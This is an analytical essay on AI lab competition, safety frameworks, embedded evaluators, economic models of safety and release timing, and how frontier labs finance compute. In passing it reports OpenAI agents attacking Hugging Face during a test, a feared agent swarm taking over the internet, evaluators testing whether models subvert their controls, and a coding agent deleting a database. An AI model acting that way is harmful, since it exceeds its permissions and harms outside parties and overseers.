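Joining makes the world safer only if a − k is less than about 3.3. Without any copying, a speed-up that adds four points (a = 4) outweighs the benefit of the lab's own caution. If copying removes five points (k = 5), joining still helps even when the speed-up adds eight. The real values of a and k are unknown, but a lab that expects to build only a fraction of the world's powerful AI has to care mostly about what the other labs do.

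Amodei hopes that a careful lab can lead its rivals to adopt safer practices, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top". He stresses that the term does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody builds unsafe AI. Rivals can use the safety techniques that a careful lab publishes, and they also compete with it for staff. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

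In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei described another way a responsible lab could change its rivals' behavior, through fear of regulation. If one lab is visibly more responsible than the others, regulators have a reason to go after the others, which may improve before any law passes. Copying driven by that fear would probably stop under a government with no interest in AI safety, though copying to attract recruits and customers could continue. The recruiting story also comes from Amodei, who has the most reason to believe it, and the rivals may have had other motives. Two cases with known dates allow a better test.

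### Safety frameworks, 2023 to 2025

A safety framework is a lab's published promise to test its models for certain dangerous abilities and to add safeguards, or hold a model back, once it passes a threshold. Anthropic announced in March 2023 that it planned such commitments. That September it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, with advice from the group now called METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Other labs followed:

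| Lab | First framework | Nearby event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Britain prepares the first AI Safety Summit |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Six weeks after the British summit |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Days before the Seoul summit |
| Meta | February 2025 | Days before the Paris summit |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | The Paris summit |

OpenAI's framework looks the most like a copy of Anthropic's. It appeared three months later and also tied safeguards to levels of dangerous ability, and no law required it. But the British government had asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its summit. In Seoul, 16 companies promised governments they would publish frameworks by the Paris summit, and Meta and xAI did so close to that deadline.

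Most likely, Anthropic and METR provided the template for these frameworks and governments set the deadlines. The template still mattered, because it let officials ask for something specific that a working company had already accepted. California has since required large developers to have such frameworks. That is a success for the race to the top, but it came largely through governments.

Publishing a framework is also easier than following one. Amodei noted in the 2025 interview that companies had adopted these policies voluntarily and complied to different degrees. OpenAI kept its framework in use, and o3 was the first model it launched under a second version (OpenAI). But a lab's power to revise its own rules includes the power to loosen them.

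### Embedded evaluators, autumn 2026

Outside testing was common by 2026. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company invites third parties to check its models and safeguards. But outsiders often saw a model only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

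In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Altman responded to Anthropic's pledge by promising the same for OpenAI on September 12, less than two weeks later. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also connects Altman's promise to the Hugging Face attack and the public alarm that followed. Both companies also signed a White House accord in which labs pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

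The two programs differ a good deal. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced employee-like access for a METR team, citing both Amodei's pledge and the accord. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto what METR publishes.

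A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR and three other assessors, each with a defined task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

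Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz gives the company credit for acting voluntarily, but notes that its announcement cites the White House accord and leaves out Altman's stronger promise.

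OpenAI copied the pledge within days, then delivered something narrower, citing an agreement with the government. The incident probably explains why both companies acted that autumn. Anthropic had promised in March 2023 to let an independent organization evaluate its models, but it offered this much access only after an accident at a rival. Anthropic's example may explain why Altman promised "employee-like" access rather than another round of outside tests.

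It is also unclear how much the practice improves safety. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help other developers move faster. That may be a good safety reason, but it also means that rivalry limits how much the public can learn from a practice meant to restrain rivalry. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to the labs, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

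Outside readers do find problems, though. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

### From preventing harm to slowing down

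In January 2026, Amodei still considered it untenable to slow AI substantially, and he favored voluntary measures by companies and limited regulation. By September he had concluded that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that labs had to slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention could keep up. His reasons were AI's growing role in speeding up its own development and the Hugging Face incident. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm of agents might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He still opposes a halt, and his proposals for laws and international coordination aim at a controlled pace.

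This changes the argument for competing. Some acceleration was acceptable under the original plan, provided that safety research accelerated too. If speed itself is now the danger, each commercial success that draws money into the field does more harm than it used to, and a good safety team can't fully make up for it. The only step in the September plan that Anthropic took alone was to admit evaluators, who can check what a lab does but don't slow it down.

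Coxon had resigned that same month. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the safety work at Anthropic and OpenAI was inadequate to the pressure around it, though he did not call it fake. He also objected to private companies deciding by themselves to build such systems, an objection that would stand even if every premise about careful labs were true. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. "We do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence," he added. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, and he and Coxon seem to disagree less about the risk than about how someone who believes in it should act.

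A month later, Bengio asked researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier labs. He rejects the argument that each company must build such AI before a less moral one does, because he thinks none of them is ready to do so safely. He writes that safety teams are not slowing the race enough and that their work sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. He grants that people inside the labs have information and resources that outsiders lack.

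If people follow his advice, the labs may keep building with fewer cautious employees. But if Amodei is right that companies change when candidates explain why they turned down a job, companies should also notice when employees explain why they quit. Benton left for METR, hoping that independent checks would shift the companies' incentives. He describes former colleagues who feel they must either continue and risk taking part in enormous harm, or stop and let less conscientious people replace them. Working for an outside evaluator avoids that choice only as long as the labs keep giving evaluators access.

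## The case that competition does more good than harm

The argument for a careful lab works only if unusually careful people run at least one of the labs. Another defense of competition does not depend on anyone's intentions. Even companies that care only about profit may develop AI safely if customers pay for safety, if letting a rival go first is sometimes profitable, and if steady progress prevents a sudden jump later. Many who take this view add that whoever holds back leaves the lead to someone worse.

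### What customers pay for

Customers have their own reasons to want safe AI. For example, a coding agent could delete a business's database. If buyers can tell which products are safe, they will pay less for unsafe ones or go to a competitor. According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), this incentive requires both the company and its customers to know how safe the product is, customers to act on that knowledge, and the company to expect to deal with the same customers and regulators for years.

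According to *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), businesses and governments tend to avoid risk, while consumers often know much less than the seller. A lab that earns its money from businesses should therefore face more commercial pressure to be safe than one that relies on consumer subscriptions.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models how competition changes that pressure. In the model, one AI developer sells access to its AI to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The chatbot saves them money, but it sometimes misbehaves, for example by giving a customer unqualified legal advice, which can damage the agency's reputation or lead to fines. The developer first decides how much safety training to give the AI and bargains with each firm over the access fee.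 The firms then add their own safety training and compete for customers.

A firm's cost per sale is a + b/N^β. Here N is the total amount of safety training behind its chatbot, a is the cost with perfect training, b is the penalty for lacking it, and β describes how quickly training helps. Each extra unit of training saves less than the one before, and the firm stops buying when a unit costs more than it saves. If the firm buys any training of its own, this happens at

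N = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

where λ is the price of a unit of training and A is the profit a firm loses when its cost per sale rises by one unit.

Competition affects safety through A in two opposing ways. A firm with lower costs takes business from its rivals, so safety is worth more to it than to the industry as a whole. But competition also reduces each firm's sales and profits, so it has less to gain from making each sale safer. If β is 1 and the firms' products are halfway between unrelated and identical, then under the formulas, each chatbot in a five-firm market gets about 53 percent more safety training than if the firms coordinated to maximize the industry's profit, but about 17 percent less than in a market with only two firms.

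The developer's training improves every customer's chatbot at once, so having more customers gives it more reason to invest. But it can recover the cost only through fees, and if it can bargain for only half of what its training is worth to the firms, it will invest less than is best for the industry. In one version with flat subscription fees, it buys a quarter of the best amount. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but they never make that offer because they bargain one at a time.

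This supports the claim that market pressure can produce safety, although the competition here is between the developer's customers. Tsoy also considers a market with several developers and finds that fees fall while safety training stays about the same, as long as switching developers is costly. If switching is free, the developers compete away all their profits and leave the market. So the model gives no reason to think that another frontier lab would make AI safer. It also assumes that extra safety training never makes an AI system less useful, and it leaves out the race to release first, which is the source of danger in models of racing. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become rarer with more training.

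### Harms to people who are not customers

Customers pay to avoid harm to themselves, but much of the harm from AI could fall on others. Askell and colleagues give the example of courts buying software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. If the software is biased, defendants suffer. Faulty brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the car's owner. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which was not buying anything from OpenAI, during a test rather than as part of a product. CNAS warns that a lab's internal use of its models is especially hard for outsiders to see, so customers can't punish a lab for taking risks there.

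Labs sometimes give up sales to protect people who aren't their customers. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found a dangerous number of unknown security flaws in software, and it did not release the model to the public. Hackers' victims would have borne most of the harm from a release, so reputation, fear of regulation and the company's own values explain the decision better than customer demand does. But as CNAS points out, each company decides for itself whether to have such safeguards.

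The companies' record on the largest risks is poor. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces grades that the Future of Life Institute gave seven AI companies in 2025 for their preparations for extreme risks. Anthropic got the best grade, a D. The institute had organized a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training, so it was not a neutral judge. Still, one would expect low grades if customers pay for reliability and nobody pays for protection against a catastrophe.

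Drug companies also gain a lot by being first, but they generally do not race to sell untested drugs. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure together make a drug company bear more of the harm its products cause. Regulators require trials before a drug goes on sale, and courts can make the company pay if the drug still harms people. Companies still compete hard to discover drugs, but they cannot get ahead by skipping the trials. This comparison is probably the best reply to the objection about third parties, because it suggests that the remedy is better rules rather than less competition.

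AI would be harder to regulate this way. A drug mostly harms the people who take it, and trials can measure that harm before the drug is sold widely. Regulators can't yet measure the dangers of an AI model nearly as well, and AI developers can move to another country more easily than companies in most industries. Liability also doesn't work for the worst disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it owns and future generations can't sue.

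The kind of liability lawmakers impose also matters. Tsoy finds that moving part of the existing liability from the firms that use AI to the developer does not change safety, since the developer charges higher fees. Liability for harms that nobody currently pays for can increase safety training, but it also lowers profits, and this may be the larger effect if training can do little to prevent those harms. A legal minimum level of safety never reduces investment in the model, though a very strict one could stop firms from using AI or drive the developer out of business.

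### When it pays to let a rival go first

The race models assume that being first is valuable, which is often false in other industries. Askell and colleagues note that later entrants to a market can use the leader's research, learn what customers want and see what regulators will allow. If the same is true of AI, companies have less reason to hurry.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that each have a product that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its product now or test it privately and decide later. An unsafe product causes a disaster as soon as it is released, and the firm then pays damages and withdraws it. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half of the market when the other firm enters.

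Some invented numbers show when this leads to haste. Selling a safe product brings in 100 per period for two periods. Each product has a 12 percent chance of being unsafe, and the damages are 900. If both firms are on the market, they split the revenue and the damages. Private tests catch every fault. A firm that releases alone in the first period can then expect

0.88 × 100 − 0.12 × 900 = −20

and if both release, each can expect −10. Together they would do better to test first. But if both products turn out to be safe, which has an 83 percent chance when their risks are moderately correlated, a firm that went first alone has a larger share in the second period, and a firm that also released early avoids being left with the smaller one.

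| First mover's later market share | Expected gain from releasing early | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 8 | Both wait |
| 70% | 17 | Both wait or both release, depending on what each expects of the other |
| 80% | 25 | Both release |

With a share of 80 percent, the gain exceeds the loss of 20, so each firm releases early whatever the other does. With 70 percent, releasing early is worthwhile only if the rival does too, because the loss is then only 10. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. Neither firm wants to race, and each would wait if it were confident that the other would. Reassurance is therefore enough to prevent this kind of race, whereas firms in the bottom row would race unless somebody stopped them.

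Now suppose the risk is much higher, the products are nearly identical, and private tests are less reliable. There is a 60 percent chance that both products are unsafe; otherwise, both are safe. Tests catch three-quarters of faults, damages are 100, and the first mover keeps only 55 percent of the market. If one firm releases its product, everyone learns whether both are safe, and the firms can expect to earn 20 between them. If both wait, they can expect only about 14. But the first to release would get just 2 of the 20 and the other would get 18, so both wait, and each expects about 7.

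In this case, rivalry makes the firms more cautious than a cartel would be. Choi and colleagues treat this as a distortion because it lowers the firms' joint profit. But they also find that when a disaster would do great harm to society and the two periods matter about equally, the best outcome is for neither firm to release early. A level of experimentation that is too low for the firms may then be right for everyone else.

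Firms are likely to rush a release when the first mover keeps a large share and the risk is moderate. They are likely to wait when the first mover's advantage is small, the risk is higher, and a rival's release reveals more than private tests do. If the risk is higher still, no firm releases early, with or without competition. Similarity between products can encourage waiting, because a firm can learn from its rival's accidents, but it can also encourage rushing, because both products are more likely to be safe, in which case the first mover's larger share is worth having.

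It is uncertain which case describes frontier AI. Choi and colleagues list several reasons to expect a first-mover advantage. Users' requests and corrections help improve a model, customers find it hard to switch systems, and a lab with a better model can use it to develop the next one faster. The evidence from the industry's history is mixed, since xAI started years late and still came close to the leaders. But having a better model speeds up development more as AI does more of the labs' research, so the advantage of being first is probably growing.

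Learning from rivals also requires knowing about their accidents. A competitor can study a failed product, but it will hear about a near miss inside another lab only if that lab discloses it. And the model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further damage. If a single failure could be irreversible, the second firm might have no chance to learn from it.

Better liability law would not be enough to prevent haste. Choi and colleagues calculate that a monopolist would release at the right time if its liability were

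L = D/(1 + C)

where D is the total harm of a disaster and C is the benefit to consumers for each dollar of the firm's profit. If consumers gain twice what the firm earns, it should pay for a third of the harm. This is less than the full harm because the firm also collects only a third of the benefit, and full liability would make it too cautious. With two firms, the same rule can make their joint interest match society's, but each can still profit by taking market share from the other. Choi and colleagues therefore suggest reducing the first-mover advantage, for example by supporting open-weight models, or having regulators assess risks before release.

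### Moving early to avoid a jump later

Another argument for speed is about compute overhang, which is computing power that nobody yet uses for the most advanced models. If AI research stopped for ten years while chips kept improving, the first lab to start again could train a far more powerful model than anyone had seen, and the world might get a decade's worth of progress in a year or two. If labs keep going, they use new chips as they arrive, and each model is only somewhat stronger than the last.

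In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* argued for a gradual transition, which would give people and governments time to understand AI, adapt the economy and pass regulations, and would let developers learn from the mistakes of weaker systems. A passage reproduced in the LessWrong post *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and Beyond* distinguishes how soon AGI arrives from the speed of the takeoff, which is how fast the first AGI leads to much stronger successors. Many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow takeoff. They expected an early start to make coordination easier, and to make a slow takeoff more likely because there would be "less of a compute overhang".

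The main reply is that the supply of chips depends on how fast AI develops, since good results attract the money that pays for chips. For example, around 2017, after several of its projects improved steadily with scale, OpenAI sought much more compute than it had originally planned. One commenter on the LessWrong post asked why somebody worried about an overhang would raise money for chip manufacturing, as Altman later did. Another argued that if AGI arrives early, labs will still have plenty of room to increase their compute, so the overhang will be large.

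Suppose that the world's AI compute triples every year while labs race, and that a pause in training would discourage enough investment to slow that growth to a factor of 1.5 a year. After a two-year pause, there would be 2.25 times as much compute as at the start, and the next model could use the whole increase at once. If the labs had kept racing, there would be nine times as much. They would have used it gradually, so the defenders of speed are right that there would have been no jump so far. But if someone then discovered a much more efficient way to train models, or a serious accident forced a pause, four times as much compute would be available for the next jump as after the two-year pause.

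The strength of the argument depends on how much of the chip supply responds to AI progress. Some of it doesn't, because chips also improve for other reasons. Researchers could also keep finding better algorithms during a pause. Even the part of the chip supply that does respond changes slowly, so if training stopped tomorrow, much of the compute that labs have already ordered would still arrive.

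The overhang argument was therefore a weak reason to hurry in 2023, when hurrying would help finance the chips that make an overhang possible. Partly because the labs did hurry, it is now a better reason to avoid an abrupt pause in training while companies keep building chips and data centers. A slowdown that also covered new chips and data centers would avoid most of the problem.

The same OpenAI statement also said that coordination to slow down "at critical junctures" would probably be important, and that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit the growth of training compute. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a response on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to an oil company promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The weakness of a plan to go fast first and slow down later is that, by the time slowing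 down matters most, the company will have more customers, investors and contracts that depend on its going faster.

### Who would take the lead

Even someone who thinks the race is dangerous may not want to lose it. In a 2023 statement, OpenAI said that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could do grievous harm to the world, as could misaligned AI. Amodei's belief that authoritarian states would continue if democracies stopped leads to a similar conclusion. According to CNAS, the United States might lose out because AI could shift the military balance, and countries that depend on a rival's AI systems would be open to economic pressure. If American labs paused until they had solved every problem of misuse and misalignment, states that accept no such limits could catch up.

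The model that Armstrong and colleagues used to show the dangers of racing also supports this argument. In it, a narrow lead forces the leader to take risks, so a country or company that gives up its lead for nothing makes the contest more dangerous. But a lead improves safety only if the leader uses some of it to be more careful.

The critics' main objection, which *Against racing to AGI* also makes, is that rivals respond when a country speeds up. CNAS accepts that the desire to stay ahead could lead developers to neglect misuse and misalignment. Rivalry between states also undermines the kind of rules that made competition tolerable in the drug industry. Choi and colleagues cite the US government's plan to "remove red tape and burdensome regulation" and a European Commission proposal to delay parts of the EU's AI law until 2027. They conclude that avoiding a global race may require the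 US and China to cooperate, as the US and the Soviet Union did on nuclear risks.

People who want to preserve a national lead need not favor maximum speed, because the gap also depends on how fast the followers move. CNAS recommends export controls on advanced chips, which would slow China without requiring American labs to go faster. Followers also learn from leaders, as Askell and colleagues point out, so a slower leader gives them less to copy. The best Chinese open-weight model is about half a year behind at cyber tasks. At least on that measure, a delay of two or three months would probably leave the American labs ahead, but a delay of a year might not.

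The argument is weaker when the feared rival is another company in the same country. A government can require all its labs to take the same precautions, so that no lab falls behind by being careful. Critics sometimes say such rules protect the existing leaders. CNAS warns that a single dominant AI company could become too important for the government to let it fail, which would make it harder to control. It also warns that having many developers would make it harder to limit access to dangerous models and to agree on safety practices.

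## Do demonstrated results bring in capital?

The arguments about competition so far all depend on labs being able to keep paying for faster development. In the simplest version of the capital loop, a lab shows what its model can do, and investors then fund it. Investors can also fund a lab on the promise of later results, as Microsoft did when it put its first billion dollars into OpenAI before the company had much to sell.

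The timing of investments since 2024 offers some evidence that results bring in capital and some that investors mostly act on expectations about the future. In the first case, large investments should follow successes and become rarer after disappointments. In the second, investors should commit money before successes and keep investing through disappointments.

### Revenue before and after coding agents

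Some of Anthropic's growth may have come at OpenAI's expense, so You and Bye add the two companies' run rates together.

| Date | Combined run rate | Growth since the previous row, as a yearly rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1-fold |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7-fold |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5-fold |

Companies usually grow more slowly as they get bigger, but these two sped up after coding agents improved in late 2025, an acceleration that You and Bye compare to the effect of ChatGPT. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 but only tripled in 2024, after the first rush of customers. Growth from coding agents may slow in the same way. The two companies' combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, to about $55 billion, and then took around four months to double again.

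The jump surprised the labs too. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI was budgeting for 2.2-fold growth in 2026 and that Anthropic expected fourfold growth or less. By May, Anthropic's run rate had grown more than fivefold, from about $9 billion to over $47 billion, so an investor who relied on the company's forecast in January would have underestimated its growth.

The combined total adds two different quantities, because only Anthropic includes the cloud providers' cut in its revenue. In September 2026, the press widely reported a $70 billion run rate for OpenAI. That figure came from an attempt to show investors OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). By OpenAI's usual method, the figure was almost $50 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion*. The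 difference matters for comparing the companies' sizes, but less for growth, as long as each company keeps its method and the cloud providers' share of its sales stays about the same.

### How Anthropic financed chips it could not yet afford

In November 2025, about two weeks before it released Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American compute. Its annualized revenue was then below $9 billion. Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt linked to the plan, most of it for chips.

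Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led a group of lenders that committed $34.5 billion to a company created solely for this transaction. The company buys more than a gigawatt's worth of TPUs, Google's AI chips, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the loans. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the hardware arrives, so that there is always equipment to seize if Anthropic stops paying.

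The lenders did not all accept the same risk. They divided the debt into three tranches, groups of loans with different claims on the rent and the chips:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Place in line for repayment | Does Broadcom cover losses? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
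| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

Broadcom, a chip company, earns money when customers install more TPUs. It pays nothing upfront. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold. The lenders get the proceeds, and Broadcom covers what the A1 and A2 lenders are still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. Epoch AI calls this vendor-supported financing because a supplier that profits from the purchase promises to cover part of the lenders' losses.

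The data centers have a similar arrangement. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build sites with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. The cloud company Fluidstack rents the sites and supplies the capacity to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At Lake Mariner, one of the five, Google can pay any missed rent and take over the lease. In exchange, Google received rights to acquire shares in the developer, TeraWulf. The lenders there still charge 7.75 percent. Epoch AI suspects they are worried about construction delays and the limits of Google's promise.

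### Results, forecasts or guarantors

Anthropic's existing sales gave the lenders little to rely on, so they could expect repayment only if revenue grew a lot or somebody else backed the loan. By a rough calculation, repaying $34.5 billion in equal yearly amounts over five years, at an average interest rate of 6 percent, would take about $8.2 billion a year. That is nine-tenths of Anthropic's revenue run rate in November 2025, before paying for data centers, electricity or staff. By May 2026, the same payments came to about a sixth of its run rate.

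Both conditions held. Broadcom or Google backs about $45 billion (91 percent) of the nearly $50 billion, though Google's promises cover only some losses. The lenders who provided most of this money were therefore relying at least as much on an older company's ability to pay as on Anthropic's.

The B tranche had no guarantor, so it is the best evidence of what lenders thought of Anthropic itself. They charged 2.75 percentage points more than on A2. If they expected to lose 60 percent of their money in a default, the higher rate would make up for an extra default risk of about 4 percent a year, or a little under one in five over the whole lease. Their real estimate was probably lower, since lenders also want to be paid for bearing risk, beyond covering their expected losses. They therefore thought that Anthropic would most likely pay.

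Epoch AI treats the 2.75 points as the maximum value of Broadcom's backing, because B is also last in line to be repaid. On the A2 loans, that would be $660 million a year. But this assumes that somebody would have lent the other $30 billion at 8.5 percent. Without Broadcom, Anthropic might have been unable to borrow much of that money at any reasonable rate.

According to Epoch AI, much of the financing came together in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue spiked. The order is not entirely clear, because the run rate more than tripled in the first quarter, when some lenders may still have been negotiating. Anthropic's run rate had also grown from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, so the lenders were expecting an existing trend to continue rather than backing a laboratory with no customers.

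Google and Broadcom had to be convinced first. They know the chips and what Anthropic has ordered, and they profit if the project goes ahead, so they can accept a risk that a pension fund or insurer would refuse. Their profit also gives them a reason to be optimistic. Lenders would most need the two companies' promises in a slump deep enough to stop Anthropic from paying, but the promises would be weakest then, because the slump would probably also hurt Broadcom's chip sales and lower the price of used TPUs.

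Anthropic's later success did not obviously make borrowing cheaper. In October 2026, Anthropic was reportedly arranging to buy more TPUs, about 1.5 gigawatts' worth, and funds connected with Blackstone planned to lend $9 billion at a yield above 10 percent (吕, 2026, *OpenAI抢跑融资、Anthropic账单压顶*). That is more than the B lenders charged when Anthropic was much smaller. The terms may be riskier, and interest rates in general were rising. But even though its sales had multiplied within a year, Anthropic was paying more to borrow because it and its competitors all wanted enormous sums at once.

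### When a result made investors sell

In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best reasoning model OpenAI then sold. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, cost less than $6 million. That figure excluded earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips, but it was still far below what people thought American labs were spending. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, erasing almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. Investors feared that if strong models needed so little compute, the labs would buy fewer chips.

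The companies that buy the chips still planned to spend more. Within two weeks of the crash, Alphabet forecast about $75 billion of capital spending for 2025, up from about $52 billion the year before, and Amazon forecast about $100 billion, up from about $83 billion. Meta kept to a large increase it had announced a few days before the crash. By July, Nvidia was worth $4 trillion, more than any company before it.

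DeepSeek's result neither caused nor stopped these increases, most of which the companies must have been planning already. A cheaper way to train a model lets a small lab catch up, but it also lets a rich lab build a stronger model with the chips it has. When each answer costs less to produce, customers may ask for many more. The investors who sold on January 27 had assumed that demand for AI was more or less fixed.

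The episode also shows why share prices are a poor measure of the labs' funding. No lab loses money when Nvidia's shares fall. The labs suffer only if their own investors, lenders and suppliers become more reluctant to fund or supply them, which mostly did not happen in early 2025.

### October and November 2026

Investors became more reluctant in October 2026. A fund that tracks chip companies fell 16.15 percent between October 2 and October 20, 吕 reports. EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026) reports that a leading index of chip shares fell for eight trading days in a row after October 6, losing 15.7 percent, while the broader S&P 500 lost only 1.6 percent between October 6 and October 19.

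Also on October 6, OpenAI released a large batch of AI-generated mathematics, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem concerning which computations are hard even to approximate. Scott Aaronson discussed the proof in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026). The release was a far more impressive demonstration of ability than anything that had persuaded Microsoft to invest in 2019, but chip shares started falling the next day.

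Financial pressures explain the sell-off much better than the proofs do. Mullick (2026), in *US chip stocks face $2 trillion loss*, attributes it to expectations of higher interest rates and to the cost of AI infrastructure. 吕 and Hof (2026), in *AI safety and financing worries multiply*, both add slower revenue growth at the leading labs. Hof also mentions the debts of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power. The chief executives of Intel and Broadcom warned that month that capital was becoming a constraint on AI's expansion. Broadcom's warning carries some weight because the company had promised to cover up to $29 billion of its customer's debts.

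*Semiconductor Index Drops 6.7% as Nasdaq Slides on AI Spending Doubts* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the chip index fell another 6.7 percent on October 22 as investors questioned the payoff from AI spending. Meta had just raised the low end of its spending forecast by $5 billion. Early in the boom, a bigger budget often looked like a sign of confidence, but by this time investors were at least as likely to see it as a cost.

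Anthropic's first days on the stock market are a second test, though a messy one. The company listed its shares on November 19 at $83. A day later, one of its mathematicians released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics, found with the company's model Claude. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Slumps Below IPO Price*, reports that the shares had fallen as low as $76 by November 24, and also points to worries about an AI bubble and a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that on December 4 the shares were trading at about $120, 45 percent above the listing price.

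A price that rises by more than half in ten days is too volatile to show how much investors value a theorem. They may also have expected such results already, in which case the news would not move the price even if they valued the ability highly. Still, two of the most striking demonstrations in AI's history did not protect the companies involved, or their suppliers, from doubts about who would pay the bills.

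### The argument that the loop is a bubble

People who call the boom a bubble claim that investors and suppliers have committed more money than customers will ever pay back, but they often accept that AI is useful. Ken Griffin, the founder of the hedge fund Citadel, said on October 20 that investors were almost certainly in a bubble, according to 吕. He was concerned that businesses vary a lot in how well they turn AI into higher productivity, but he still expected some companies to be long-term winners.

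Anthropic's filings are the best place to examine whether results bring in capital, because a company selling shares to the public has to disclose its obligations. 吕 reports that a draft in October showed more than $600 billion of compute commitments. The amended filing of November 2 listed $895.4 billion in total purchase and lease commitments, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026) gives $900.9 billion at the time of the listing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the November 2 total excludes another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments.

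Only $70 billion of this falls due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That is about equal to Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. The company also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, Nolan reports, and has since raised about $81 billion by selling shares. With these funds, it could pay $70 billion a year for three years with no revenue.

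The danger is in the later years, and it depends mostly on how fast revenue grows. If Anthropic had to pay the filing's remaining $825 billion evenly over six years, a schedule assumed here for illustration, it would owe about $138 billion a year. Revenue would take four years to match that amount if it grew by 20 percent a year, but only six months if it kept growing by 47 percent a quarter, as it did in the third quarter.

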